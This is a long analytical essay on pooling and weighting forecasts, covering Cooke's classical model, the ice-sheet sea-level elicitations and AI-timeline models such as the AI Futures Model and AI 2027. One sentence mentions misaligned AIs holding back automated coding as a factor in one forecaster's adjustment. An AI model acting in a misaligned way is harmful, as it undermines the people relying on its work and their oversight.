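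Cooke's tests reach a little further into the tails because the experts gave 5th and 95th percentiles. The true answer should exceed a correct 95th percentile about 29 times in 580 questions, which is enough to show whether a method's ranges are generally too narrow. But each study has only about twelve test questions, so this should happen less than once per study on average. The data don't test the shape of the curve beyond the 95th percentile.

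Weekly forecasts of Covid deaths come closest to a real test of tails. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng scored the pooling rules against actual deaths in 52 places at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th. The linear pool did best between about the 40th and 80th percentiles, but quantile averaging was clearly better in the upper tail. Over the whole distribution, quantile averaging scored about 4.5% worse than the linear pool across all the places but 12% better on the national total. The best rule for the upper tail differed from state to state in the early data, so Yu and colleagues built a rule that changes gradually along the distribution.

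These results suggest that the linear pool is not always the safe choice. If each source is well calibrated and they differ only modestly, the linear pool is too wide, as McAndrew and colleagues point out, and it overstates the tails. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging for this reason, but only after correcting each weather model against past observations. Nobody can make that correction for an ice-sheet model's projections of 2100 or a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. If the sources are overconfident, the linear pool's extra width can improve its calibration.

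Most research on pooling offers little help with long-range forecasts. Only 22 of the 53 studies that McAndrew and colleagues reviewed scored their forecasts with a formal measure. The others often went unscored because the outcome lay too far in the future, as with a forecast of rainfall over the next million years.

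## Can forecasts be weighted by tested accuracy?

Most pooling rules need weights, but forecasts of 2070 or 2100 cannot be scored for decades. Structured expert judgment instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Both ice-sheet elicitations used the best-known version, Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from the late 1980s.

### How the classical model scores an expert

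For each test question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

The first score, statistical accuracy, is a p-value: the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would miss those shares by at least as much as this expert did. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simpler version that counts only the answers outside the expert's 5th to 95th percentile range. With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside. The p-value is 0.07 if three do, 0.01 if four do and 0.002 if five do. The full version uses all four bins. If s_k is the share of answers in bin k and p_k is the expected share, the analyst computes

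T = 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

for N questions and looks up the p-value in a standard table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). A perfect match gives T = 0 and a score of 1.

The other score, informativeness, rewards narrow distributions. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of that interval covered by bin k, the expert's informativeness is

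I = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / r_k),

averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the interval.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their statistical accuracy and informativeness scores, and is zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. Accuracy scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, while informativeness scores differ by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges cannot make up for bad misses. The cut-off is there so that experts' best long-run strategy is to state what they believe. The theory does not determine the cut-off's value, and analysts often try every possible value and keep the one that gives the pooled forecast the best score.

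Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, so the expected counts in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1. On a typical question, they give the percentiles in the table, and the interval runs from 0 to 120.

| | Answers in each bin | Accuracy | Typical percentiles | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 10, 40, 70 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 84% |
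| Expert B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 16% |
| Expert C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 90, 100, 110 | 1.36 | 0.0002 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.01 removes C, half of whose ranges missed the true answer. Suppose the question of interest is whether some dangerous threshold will be passed, and A gives 3%, B gives 5% and C gives 20%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 9.3%, while the tested weights give 3.3%, which is almost two thirds lower. C deserved a low score for being overconfident, but correcting that means widening C's distribution, which would not necessarily lower the estimated probability of passing the threshold.

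On real panels, too, performance weighting can give a few experts all the weight. Colson and Cooke describe nine specialists who estimated damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion, and only two of them received any weight. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.93 for accuracy, and the equally weighted pool scored 0.04. The two pools had similar medians, but the equally weighted pool's uncertainty ranges were about a third wider.

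### What the weights did to the ice-sheet tail

The 2018 ice-sheet study gave weight only to the eight experts who scored above a cut-off of 0.01, six from the Washington workshop and two from the one near London. A cut-off of 0.399 would have given the best pooled score but left only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose the lower cut-off to keep both workshops represented, which reduced the pooled score from 0.49 to 0.48.

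Weighting experts by performance made the upper tail thinner. Kurowicka and colleagues compared equal and performance weights for 2100 on the 5 °C path, leaving out the links between ice-sheet processes. Equal weights gave a median of 46 cm and a 95th percentile of 173 cm, while performance weights gave 48 cm and 148 cm. The effect was larger in a pilot study for 3 °C of warming, where only two of the nine experts received any weight based on performance. Performance weighting lowered the 95th percentile from 112 cm to 72 cm and the median from 58 cm to 31 cm. In the pilot, the choice of weights affected the results far more than the links between ice sheets did. The gap between experts and models in 2018 would therefore have been even wider with equal weights.

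Concentrating the weight on a few experts also makes the result depend on how they read the questions. Four of the 2018 experts had counted all the ice crossing the grounding line, although some of that ice already displaces seawater and adds nothing to sea level. One of the four had a large weight, so the organisers corrected that expert's Antarctic figures using a ratio from an ice-sheet model.

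### Does it beat a plain average?

Weighted forecasts could be checked against what eventually happened, but the organisers later observed the real answers in only two of the 45 studies in Cooke's first database, so researchers have had to use the test questions instead. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but this comparison is close to circular because it scored the weights on the questions that had set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to early comparisons of this kind because they reused both the questions and the score that had produced the weights.

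A fairer test scores the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and scored the forecast for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

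Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one forecaster gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands five heads and five tails. If each forecaster is weighted by the probability they gave to the results, the weights are equal and the pooled forecast is 50% heads. If one of the tails is removed, the first forecaster gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens if any other toss is removed. The bias is real, but a weight that changes fourfold because of one coin toss isn't very trustworthy.

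Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani (2014) avoided the problem by splitting the test questions in every possible way, setting the weights on one part and scoring them on the other. Performance weights scored better in 45 of 62 studies. Later checks found errors in their code that affected a few cases, and Colson and Cooke had not recalculated the 62 results when they published. Eggstaff and colleagues had also split some large studies into smaller ones with the same experts, so the 62 were not independent. Without the split studies and those that overlapped with the newer set, performance weights scored better in 31 of 40. In the 33 newer studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions, and performance weights scored better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001.

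The advantage of performance weighting is probably real, but smaller than it first looked. The performance-weighted pool's combined score was 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions that set the weights, and 1.4 times on the held-back ones. The advantage on the held-back questions came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted pools about twice as informative as the equal ones, though their accuracy scores were only about three quarters as high. Accepting lower accuracy for narrower ranges is reasonable for a typical engineering question, but doubtful when the main worry is that the range is already too narrow.

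For the 2012 ice-sheet panel, the performance-weighted pool scored worse than the equally weighted one at every training size except the smallest. With weights set on 80% of the questions, it scored 12% worse.

Much of this evidence comes from the method's own developers and uses the method's own score. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) used other scoring rules on an elicitation for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The classical model, equal weights and a structured meeting in which the experts agreed on a single distribution all beat the individual experts. The meeting did best, but a single elicitation can't settle much.

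### When one cause drives many answers

The p-value assumes that the test questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, worked out what happens when they share a cause, such as a surge in political violence that raises the answers for several regions. Experts who didn't expect the surge then miss many questions together. In simulations with strong dependence, the usual p-value fell below 0.05 for 39% of perfectly calibrated experts with 30 questions and 68% with 100, instead of the correct 5%. Adding questions increased the error because the apparent evidence grew much faster than the real evidence.

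Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of questions in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. In three real panels, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, adding questions can never provide more information than 3.7/ρ independent ones would, which is fewer than 15 when ρ is 0.25.

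The correction makes the scores less misleading, but it didn't improve the pooled forecasts in Calleo's simulations. It restored some weight to badly calibrated experts as well as good ones. Pools that weighted experts in proportion to their scores had errors 13–19% smaller than equal weighting. Pools with an optimised cut-off, which mostly relied on one or two people, did little or no better than equal weighting.

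### What sixteen questions can show about a tail

On the 2018 study's sixteen test questions, an expert whose 95th percentiles are exactly right has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of seeing no answer above them. An expert whose 95th percentiles are exceeded 10% of the time, twice as often as they should be, has a 19% chance. A record with no answers above the 95th percentile is therefore only 2.4 times as likely to come from the first expert as from the second.

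The score is also less sensitive to the upper tail than this suggests, because it judges all four bins together. An expert whose sixteen answers fall 0, 8, 8 and 0 across the bins gets an accuracy of 0.34. An expert whose answers fall 1, 6, 6 and 3 still gets 0.26, despite being surprised on the high side almost four times as often as expected. Both pass easily, but a test of the upper bin alone would give the second expert 0.04.

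Reliably telling a 5% miss rate from a 10% one takes far more questions. A test that wrongly flags a calibrated expert 5% of the time and catches one with a 10% miss rate 80% of the time needs about 150 independent questions. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. No number of questions would show whose 99th percentile is better, because the score counts an answer just above the 95th percentile the same as one ten times as high.

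Another difficulty is that the test questions may have little to do with the forecast. One of the 2012 test questions asked for the average climatic balance (snow gained minus ice melted) of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10. A glaciologist who answers such questions well knows the observations and how much they vary. But the answer has no obvious bearing on whether tall ice cliffs in West Antarctica will undergo runaway collapse, which nobody has observed. Two experts with identical scores could reasonably give very different probabilities for such a collapse.

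In their 2016 reply to de Vries and van de Wal, Bamber and colleagues conceded that measurements may be unable to validate the ice-sheet models, but reasonably argued that measurements can validate the experts who judge the uncertainty. Climate modellers already do something similar when they exclude models that reproduce past Arctic temperatures badly. Weighting everyone equally isn't neutral either, because most experts do badly on the test. Of about 320 experts in the 33 newer studies, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, so an equal-weight pool consists mostly of people whose ranges failed.

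Testing experts on measurable quantities is a good way to detect overconfidence. An expert whose ranges are too narrow on those quantities probably has tails that are too thin elsewhere, and sixteen questions are enough to catch the worst cases. But the expert with the highest score doesn't necessarily have the best tail estimates. An assessor who cares about extremes has good reason to exclude only the experts who do badly on the test, then spread the weight widely among the rest.

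### Weights set by opinion

No one ran this kind of test on the AI forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed. Epoch AI's weights, such as 0.50 for biological anchors and 0.28 for Davidson's semi-informative priors, came from staff opinion. Staff judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem. Individual weights ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 for semi-informative priors and from 0.01 to 0.18 for the survey of AI researchers.

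Weights based on opinion can reflect things that can't be tested, such as whether a model's structure makes sense, but they can also reflect whether the raters already agree with its conclusion. Epoch AI staff who gave more weight to biological anchors also tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast, which might be because they had thought carefully about the method or just because they liked its dates. The evidence on experts' ratings of one another is discouraging. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which those ratings correlated with years of experience and publication records, but not with performance on questions with known answers. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI's staff were rating models as well as people.

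Track records had some influence on the weights. The whole brain emulation model got a low weight partly because the compute projections it relied on had not come true. Samotsvety's contest results probably helped it get the largest weight among the judgment-based forecasts. But those contests covered many subjects, mostly over short horizons, and the staff used intuition to convert the results into a weight.

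### A test for AI forecasters

Forecasting accuracy could be tested on benchmark scores, the time horizons METR publishes, the computation used in the largest training runs, chip sales and AI companies' revenue, which all resolve within months. Survey organisers could ask their respondents and the people who run the models for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each quantity a few months ahead. They should score a trend line with an error band on the same quantities, since individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat trend extrapolation. The test shouldn't include questions whose answers anyone could look up. Colson and Cooke warn that experts do no better than others on such almanac questions, and that scores on them don't predict performance in the expert's own field.

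A model can be tested only on quantities it contains. Cotra's model gives distributions for spending on training, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and the AI Futures Model gives them for time horizons and coding uplift. Davidson's semi-informative priors contain none of these. They give transformative AI a very low probability of arriving in any single year, and in most past years every other source did too. A test on resolved questions would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether to trust the outside views, which caused most of the gap between models and judgments in 2022. Such a test could help readers choose between the inside-view models and the surveys.

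The modellers would also have to freeze a version before the outcomes are known. The AI Futures Project revises its parameters every few months, which is sensible forecasting, but a model that has already been updated on an unexpected result shouldn't get credit for predicting it.

Dependence between questions is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects, because the speed of AI progress affects so many of the answers. Suppose a panel answers ten questions about benchmarks and progress turns out faster than it expected. Five answers land above its 95th percentiles and five between the median and the 95th. The classical score is about 0.00002, and any normal cut-off would exclude the panel. If the ten questions carry only as much information as three independent ones, Calleo's correction raises the score to 0.07, and the panel is kept. The record since 2022 looks rather like this example,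 so the choice between the two calculations could determine whether broad surveys get any weight.

Adding more benchmarks won't fix that. The organisers would do better to mix in questions with other drivers, such as electricity prices or chip costs, and to repeat the exercise every year so that the results cover several separate surprises. They should also report how often outcomes exceeded each forecaster's 95th percentile, separately from the overall score, because a forecaster who is regularly surprised by fast progress is most likely to understate the chance of an early arrival.

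Language models could be tested in the same way as human judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to weight several models by their performance on questions with known answers. The method gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it was not best on every measure. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were included. This fits the evidence from human panels, where testing seems to help mainly by identifying the worst judges.

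The most valuable questions for testing forecasters would be about the process in dispute, which for AI in 2026 is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the sort of quantity to ask about, though people disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Unlike the collapse of ice cliffs, this feedback has already begun, so forecasts about it can be checked publicly every few months. A good record on its early stages would still be weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict a runaway.

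## Can judgment and models be joined inside one forecast?

A weight applies to a source's whole distribution. But an ice-sheet model may describe the likely outcomes well and the extremes badly, and an expert who can't sensibly estimate when advanced AI will arrive may know a lot about one of the quantities that determine the date. Some forecasters therefore take different parts of the distribution from different sources. Others use judgment to set a model's inputs or correct its output by hand.

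### Models in the middle, the widest projection at the ends

Grandey and colleagues combined the Sixth Report's four sea-level projections into one, which they call a fusion. They assumed that the two projections from groups of ice-sheet models are reliable about the most likely outcomes but give too narrow a range overall, and that the two low-confidence projections, one from the ice-cliff model and one from the expert elicitation, are informative about the extremes.

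The method works on percentiles. Let W₁(p) to W₄(p) be the values that the four projections give at percentile p, written as a fraction. The central curve is the average of the two model groups,

M(p) = (W₁(p) + W₂(p)) / 2.

The outer curve, B(p), is the highest of the four values above the median and the lowest of the four below it. The fused value is

F(p) = w(p) × M(p) + (1 − w(p)) × B(p).

The weight w(p) is 1 from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, so the fused value there is the model average. The weight falls linearly to 0 on either side, as (1 − p)/0.17 above the 83rd percentile and p/0.17 below the 17th. At the 95th percentile, w is 0.05/0.17, so the fused value is about 29% model average and 71% widest projection.

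Under very high emissions, the fusion has a median of 0.8 m in 2100 and a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.5 to 1.9 m. The chance of more than a metre is 16%, compared with 2% to 51% across the four separate projections. Under low emissions, the range is 0.3 to 1.0 m and the chance of more than a metre is 4%.

One argument for merging judgment and models is consistency. When the IPCC pools many ice-sheet models into one ensemble, it treats disagreement between them as probability, but it left disagreement between methods as separate curves. Grandey and colleagues treat both kinds of disagreement as probability.

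The fusion can be compared with ordinary averaging using the two bell curves from the pooling example, the model's narrow one centred on 0.7 m and the experts' wide one centred on 1.0 m. With the model in the middle and the experts at the ends, the fusion gives a 5.8% chance of more than 1.5 m, which is closer to the linear pool's 7.9% than to quantile averaging's 2.3%. But it gives only a 14% chance of more than 1 m, compared with 26% from the linear pool, 50% from the experts and 2.3% from the model.

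### What the cut at the 83rd percentile decides

Grandey and colleagues chose the 17th and 83rd percentiles to match the IPCC's likely range. That range is a reporting convention, and nothing about ice makes the models reliable up to the 83rd percentile and steadily less reliable beyond it. The table repeats the example with other cutoffs.

| Part of the distribution that comes from the model alone | More than 1.0 m | More than 1.5 m |
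|---|---|---|
| 5th to 95th percentile | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 17th to 83rd percentile (the fusion) | 14% | 5.8% |
| 25th to 75th percentile | 18% | 7.1% |
| Median only | 28% | 9.8% |
| Linear pool, for comparison | 26% | 7.9% |

Moving the cut changes the chance of exceeding 1 m sixfold and the chance of exceeding 1.5 m fourfold. The cut also leaves a kink in the curve at the example's 83rd percentile, 0.84 m, where the probability density drops to a seventh of its value. That drop is hard to defend as a belief about sea level.

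The real 16% depends on the cut in the same way. The fusion's 83rd percentile is 0.9 m. Just beyond that percentile, the curve starts climbing towards the outer projection, whose 83rd percentile is 1.6 m, so it passes a metre almost at once. Any height slightly above 0.9 m therefore has slightly less than a 17% chance of being exceeded. The 16% is mostly a consequence of where the fusion stops using the models.

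The assumption about the ends has its own weakness. Because the outer curve takes the highest value at each percentile, adding a fifth projection can widen it but never narrow it. In a linear pool, a careless extreme projection has only as much influence as its weight, but here it could set the whole upper tail, so the method is only as good as the choice of which projections to include.

The IPCC's 1995 projection of total sea-level rise was right to within about a centimetre after thirty years, which supports trusting the models for the centre of the forecast. But the ice-sheet experts disagreed with the models about the centre as well as the tails. On the 5 °C path, which is close to very high emissions, they thought the rise by 2100 was about as likely as not to exceed 1.11 m, while the fusion puts that chance below 16%. If the experts were right that the models leave out important processes,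 the centre is too low as well. Grandey and colleagues suggested weighting the candidate projections by the experts' votes if a panel cannot agree on which ones belong in the centre.

### Why the fusion does not carry over to AI

The ice-sheet ensembles have roughly the same middle of the distribution, and the elicitation adds the dangerous extreme. AI forecasts differ even in their medians. In 2026 the median was between 2027 and 2032 in the best-known extrapolations, around 2050 or later in the expert panel's forecast, and after 2100 in the outside views.

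The dangerous end, early arrival, also comes from the other kind of source. Extrapolations are usually the earliest forecasts, so if an assessor puts them in the centre, the expert panel influences only the late end. If the panel goes in the centre, the extrapolations are confined to the earliest 17% of the distribution. The choice of centre therefore settles most of the argument, and forecasters disagree about the centre.

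Like quantile averaging, the fusion breaks down at the late end if a source gives "never" some probability. Suppose the panel's 20% for "after 2100 or never" were all "never". The outer curve would be infinite above the 80th percentile and the fused date would be infinite above the 83rd, so the fusion would give "never" a 17% chance. It would give the same 17% if the panel had given "never" 40%.

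It makes more sense to use a model up to some date and the panel after that, conditional on AGI not having arrived by then. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted. METR's time-horizon trend began in 2019, so the rule supports extrapolating it into the early 2030s but not to 2050. For example, a model might give 60% by 2039, while the panel gave roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2039, the panel's figures imply a 20/80, or 25%, chance that it arrives by 2050. The combined forecast for 2050 is then 60% + 40% × 25% = 70%, and the same method gives 90% for 2100. This leaves a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, and it uses the model for the years closest to its data. Choosing the joining date still takes judgment, and the early tail comes entirely from the model.

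### Using judgment to set a model's inputs

Experts often find it easier to judge an outcome than the inputs that produce it. A glaciologist may have a view on how much Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100 but no view on the value of a coefficient in a simplified ice model. Probabilistic inversion starts from the experts' distribution of outcomes and searches for a distribution of inputs that makes the model reproduce it.

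In an invented example, an AI model produces 1,000 simulated futures, and advanced AI arrives before 2030 in 50 of them. A panel gives that outcome a 20% chance. The analyst gives each of the 50 early runs a weight of 4 and each of the other 950 a weight of about 0.84, so that the early runs make up 20% of the total. AI strongly speeds up AI research in 40 of the early runs and 160 of the others, so the reweighting raises the probability of this feedback from 20% (200 of 1,000 runs) to 29%. The panel may never have thought about feedback, but under this model its date forecast implies a view about it, which the analyst can compare with evidence or put to the panel.

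*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* (Fuller, Wong and Keller, 2017) applies the method to a simple model of a round, symmetrical ice sheet. In the model, rapid disintegration begins when the temperature passes a threshold, then proceeds at a fixed rate. The threshold, the rate and 13 other inputs are uncertain. The expert judgment comes from an earlier assessment by Pfeffer and colleagues, which implied that Antarctica would add between 128 and 619 mm to sea level by 2100.

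That assessment did not specify a probability distribution, so Fuller and colleagues tried three. A uniform distribution made every value in the range equally likely. A bell curve put the ends of the range two standard deviations from the middle. A beta distribution had the same hard limits as the uniform one but gave more weight to lower values. For each, a sampling algorithm took five million steps through the possible inputs, favouring combinations whose result for 2100 was likely under the assumed distribution. Fuller and colleagues then repeated this, adding evidence from past climates and recent ice loss.

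The first two columns of figures below come directly from the three assumed curves. The last column shows the model's 95th percentile for 2100 once the observations are included.

| Reading of the expert range | More than 500 mm | More than 619 mm | 95th percentile from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24% | 0 | 58 cm |
| Bell curve | 15% | 2.3% | 55 cm |
| Beta | 4.7% | 0 | 49 cm |
| No expert range, observations only | | | 75 cm |

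The choice of curve changes the probability of exceeding 500 mm by a factor of five. Above 619 mm the order changes, because the uniform distribution, which gave the most probability to high values, gives none beyond its upper limit. Fuller and colleagues concluded that the projections depended considerably on how they interpreted the expert judgments, especially in the tails.

Adding the experts' judgment also made the upper tail thinner, lowering the 95th percentile from 75 cm to between 49 and 58 cm. In the 2018 elicitation, judgment made the tail fatter, and the experts put the 95th percentile for West Antarctic ice discharge alone at 91 cm. The results differ mainly because the 2018 organisers asked the experts for their own 95th percentiles, while Fuller and colleagues had only a range and had to decide what lay outside it.

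The observations did help with some inputs. Under the bell curve, they raised the 5th percentile of the temperature threshold from −0.6 °C to 1.9 °C. But they provided little information about the rate of disintegration and barely changed the projections for 2100. Fuller and colleagues presented the work as a demonstration of the method, and it also shows the risk. After millions of simulated ice sheets, the tail for 2100 still came mostly from a curve fitted to two numbers.

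#### Filtering a model to match an estimate

Lifland and colleagues did something close to an inversion when they kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, with METR's estimate in place of the experts' range. Their model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the filtered forecast relies on extreme values from input distributions that the forecasters had mostly guessed.

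Filtering on a single value also treats the estimate as exact. METR's range for the overall acceleration at Anthropic was roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz, and the share due to AI was a guess. Suppose a model gives 60% to a speed-up of 1.2, 36% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7. Suppose also that METR would have been 30% as likely to report its estimate if the true speed-up were 1.2 as if it were 1.7, and 60% as likely if it were 1.4. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these relative likelihoods and rescaling gives 41%, 50% and 9%. The chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up rises but stays low, so the forecast would move much less than it does under the filter.

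That arithmetic assumes the model's original 4% was correct, but that figure may have been the real mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion. Filtering cannot find such errors, because it keeps every run that matches, including those that match for the wrong reason. But the surviving runs can be checked against other evidence. In the typical one, AI's research judgment had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results that the AI Futures Project cited in August put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-judgment tasks whose answers a grader could verify. This gives the surviving runs some support, though only on verifiable tasks.

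### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates research at a leading AI company. Researchers, AI systems and chips for experiments produce better algorithms, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms and more training computation raise effective compute, which makes the AI systems more capable and so increases their contribution to research. The AI Futures Project runs the simulation many times, drawing the inputs from each forecaster's probability distributions.

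The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, and the stage ends with the automated coder. In the second, AI catches up with the best humans in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The speed of this last stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With the December 2025 median inputs, if only taste was improving, each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the one before, so there was no runaway. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

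When the automated coder arrives depends mainly on how much effective compute it requires. Nobody can observe that requirement, so the forecasters infer it from a measurable quantity they call an anchor. The original anchor was METR's time horizon, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue.

| Anchor | What the forecasters extrapolate | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
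| Time horizon | The length of tasks that AIs can complete | How long a task an automated coder could complete |
| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up programmers | Today's speed-up and how fast it is growing |
| Revenue | The leading developer's annual revenue | How much revenue an automated coder would bring |

The time-horizon guess is the hardest. In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not know whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough for an automated coder or whether it would need to be 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years takes about ten doublings, or more than three years at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the gap shrinks, but nobody knows by how much. Replacing that accelerating trend with a steady one moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder from about 2029 to 2034.

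The coding uplift anchor has a clearer target and gets the most weight. For revenue, the forecasters fit a curve relating the leading developer's revenue to Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. They assume growth will slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. If an automated coder required a hundred times today's revenue, slowing from tenfold to sixfold growth would alone delay it by about seven months, from two years to two years and seven months.

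Each forecaster chooses weights for the three anchors, and the combined forecast is a linear pool of the three results. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the anchors gave almost the same date. He called the three answers independent and took their agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence.

The three forecasts are not fully independent, because one person guessed the inputs for all of them and they share the same simulation, with the same assumptions about chips, researchers and diminishing returns. Lifland also looked at the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his own uplift inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is still some evidence, because the anchors use different data and a serious contradiction between them would have been a bad sign.

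### Three forecasters, three ways of adjusting

The forecasters then decide how far to depart from the model's output. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he had not found and because a shortage of training data might slow progress in a way the model leaves out. He also raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 he still moved the model's forecast later for the same reasons.

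Kokotajlo distrusted his own intuition that the automated coder was less than five years away, and in December he mostly deferred to the model, keeping its median but widening both tails. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In August he kept the model's output nearly unchanged. He became slightly more confident because the anchors agreed, and moved the date one month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

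The August output gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80%. Some of the factors he listed pointed to earlier dates, such as AI spending estimates that had not changed since December. Others pointed to later dates, including the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AIs would hold back automated coding, and the effect of factors he had not thought of.

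Lowering two numbers by ten points looks arbitrary, but it has a simple interpretation. Suppose Halstead gave the model a 75% chance of being roughly right. To arrive at his figures, he would need to believe that if the model is wrong, the chance is 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

Other weights would fit equally well. For example, a 20% chance that the model is wrong would fit with an alternative forecast of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. If a forecaster states both the weight and the alternative, readers can dispute each, which they can't do if given only the 60%. Stating both matters most for the early tail, which Halstead's two figures leave undetermined. If the model is wrong because it underestimates feedback, early arrival is more likely than the model predicts, and a general discount for error would lower that probability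 when it should be raised.

Halstead handled the later stages more transparently. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which would shorten the period between the automated coder and an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He therefore capped this period in each simulated run, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for delays that an idealised model might miss. Half of the caps are five years or less, so they halve the chance that the period lasts longer than five years. Readers who disagree with these numbers can change them and rerun the forecast.

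### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The AI Futures Project's earlier model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, gave a median date of 2027 or 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder. In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model's code and documentation.

The main target was the shape of the time-horizon curve. In the version to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, n doublings take

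T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

This never exceeds T₀/α, which is 45 months, however large n gets. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When one person changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The forecasters had also fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty, although it influenced the result more than almost any other input.

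The physicist then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With so little data, the choice of curve determined the early tail.

A second complaint was that some of the judgment looked like modelling. The forecasters preferred another version of the model, which began with the date when AIs would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In their documentation, they fitted a curve to past scores and got a date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulations instead used ranges that Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic had entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

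Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the critic $500 for finding errors, corrected some of the documentation and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, but they kept the acceleration. They expected doublings of task length to get easier eventually, because going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. They had too little data to test this, but thought that leaving out an important process would be worse than guessing its strength. They also defended adjusting fitted curves by intuition. After the corrections, the model still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

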